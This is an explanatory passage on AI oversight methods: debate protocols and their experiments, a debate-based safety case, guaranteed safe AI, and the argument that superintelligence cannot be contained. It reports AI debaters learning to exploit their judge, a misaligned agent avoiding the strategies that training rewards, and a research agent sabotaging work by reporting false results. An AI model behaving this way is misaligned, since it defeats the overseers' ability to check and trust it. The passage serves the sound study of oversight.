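Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. If each of these studies has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the majority verdict changes at most 20% of the time, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10.

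The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct, so it can reject a correct argument that depends on every link in a long chain. Soundness doesn't require stability, but the protocol needs stable arguments to be useful.

The guarantee also weakens as debates get longer. With a ρ of 4 and a debate three levels deep, the theorem guarantees correct answers more than 95% of the time if each of Alice's two conditions fails on at most 1 in 25,600 questions. The guarantee also depends on the proof being correct, and an earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors later corrected.

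The three protocols make different demands on the debaters:

| Protocol | Comparison between the debaters | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Evenly matched | Both can play close to perfectly |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Dishonest side may be far stronger | The AI can write out an argument that people could check |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimator needs more computing | The prover has a stable argument and knows every subclaim |

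### Experiments with debate

The theorems don't show whether real AIs and judges behave as assumed. In their first experiment, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and let it see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, this rose to 88.9% if the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, and to 74.4% if not.

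In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models that had read a story and could quote from it. The judge had to answer questions about the story without seeing it. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. These large gains came from a gap in information, so the judges might have done just as well by reading the story.

Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, added mathematics, coding and logic questions for which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. But debate was reliably better than having judges answer without help only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see; otherwise, the results were mixed. From their experiment, Engels and colleagues estimated that a judge far less capable than the debaters would do little better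 than chance.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some support to the claim that lying is harder. The study measured the models' beliefs before having them debate. The questions were subjective, however, so the finding doesn't show that the judges reached the truth.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what makes debate work when no information is hidden from the judge. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. The table compares debate with a version that had no critic.

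| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

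The size of the gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain these results, since the coding pair with the widest gap gained nothing. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A capability gap can therefore help the overseer if the more capable AI points out errors, though this rule is tentative because it rests on five pairs. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and later rounds of debate added nothing measurable.

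People may benefit more from debate than weaker AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which non-experts judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known technologies. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, which helps explain why initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. The judges' final accuracy, only 7.6 points above guessing, is more relevant to oversight than the size of their improvement.

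Human panels with weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. This is encouraging because Irving and colleagues had suggested voting as a remedy for biased judges. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. On some panels, judges who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than judges who alone had a wrong one.

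These experiments mostly used debaters that hadn't been trained to win debates, although the safety argument depends on training. Carro and colleagues describe two recent studies that did use training. In one, a weaker AI judge improved a model's mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate reduced cheating compared with a standard training method. The first study raises a concern about premise 3, because a judge who is good enough for untrained debaters may not be good enough for trained ones.

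### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to rely on such training. Their example is an AI research agent that could sabotage its company's work by reporting false results. The argument, which belongs with the trustworthiness arguments described earlier, has four main claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
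2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some mistakes.

The second claim covers most of the issues discussed so far, including the balance between debaters, the judge's threshold and obfuscated arguments. The first claim can fail if a misaligned agent avoids trying the strategies that training would reward. The fourth claim limits where a developer can use the argument. An agent that is honest 95% of the time would mislead its company on about 50 of 1,000 questions, which might be acceptable for routine experiments but not if one false answer could cause a catastrophe.

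Buhl and colleagues say the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that developers tend to use alignment safety cases to justify a system they have already built, whereas engineers in other industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another proposal asks for proofs about what an AI will do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The safety argument is:

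1. The world model covers every effect that matters.
2. The specification rules out every catastrophe.
3. The verifier accepts a plan only if the plan meets the specification in the world model.
4. So no accepted plan causes a catastrophe.

Premise 3 can hold however large the capability gap is, because a simple program can check each step of a formal proof that only a very capable AI could have found. Premise 1 is harder to ensure. If the world model has no variable for atmospheric oxygen, the verifier can correctly accept a proof that the oxygen-consuming plan in Russell's ocean example is safe.

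A more capable AI is more likely to find such a plan. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 has a harmful effect that the world model omits, and that these plans look best according to the model. An AI that considers 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one, while an AI that considers 100,000 almost certainly will. Better modellers could reduce the share of such plans to one in a million, which would lower the second AI's chance to about 10%. The risk depends on how widely the AI searches compared with how well people have described the world, so premise 1 still depends on the capability gap.

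Developers can limit the problem by using the method for narrow tasks. For example, a program that sorts a list has few effects, and people can state exactly what it should do. Developers can also make the world model cautious, so that it treats unfamiliar actions as possibly harmful and the verifier rejects them. But this only helps if the model correctly identifies which actions are unfamiliar, and the added caution could rule out much of the work that people want from an advanced AI.

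### Whether containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no checking procedure can guarantee safety in general. Their argument uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. In outline, the argument is:

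1. To contain any possible AI, people need a procedure that always correctly decides whether a program will harm anyone.
2. Take any harmless program, and add an instruction to do something harmful once it stops.
3. The new program does harm only if the original one stops.
4. So the procedure from premise 1 would solve the halting problem.
5. No procedure can do that, so perfect containment is impossible.

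The argument does not depend on the capability gap, so it applies even if the overseer is far more capable than the AI. It would also apply to a general procedure for checking accounting software. People do sometimes prove that particular programs are safe, so the argument can't show that all such proofs are impossible.

Premise 1 requires more than a developer needs. A developer can refuse to run any program that the checker can't prove safe, even if some of the rejected programs are harmless. For example, a program might search for an odd perfect number and stop when it finds one. (A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, equals the sum of its smaller divisors.) Nobody knows whether an odd one exists, so a cautious checker would reject the program. It could accept a similar program that gives up after a million numbers, because that program must stop. If developers run only programs built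 to be checkable, the halting problem doesn't prevent them from having a sound checker.

The reply refutes the claim that containment is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that an advanced AI can be built this way. Today's language models already do a fixed amount of calculation for each word they produce, so limiting the number of words guarantees that they stop. Proving that the words are harmless is difficult because it depends on what people and computers do after receiving them, so the proof again relies on the world model.
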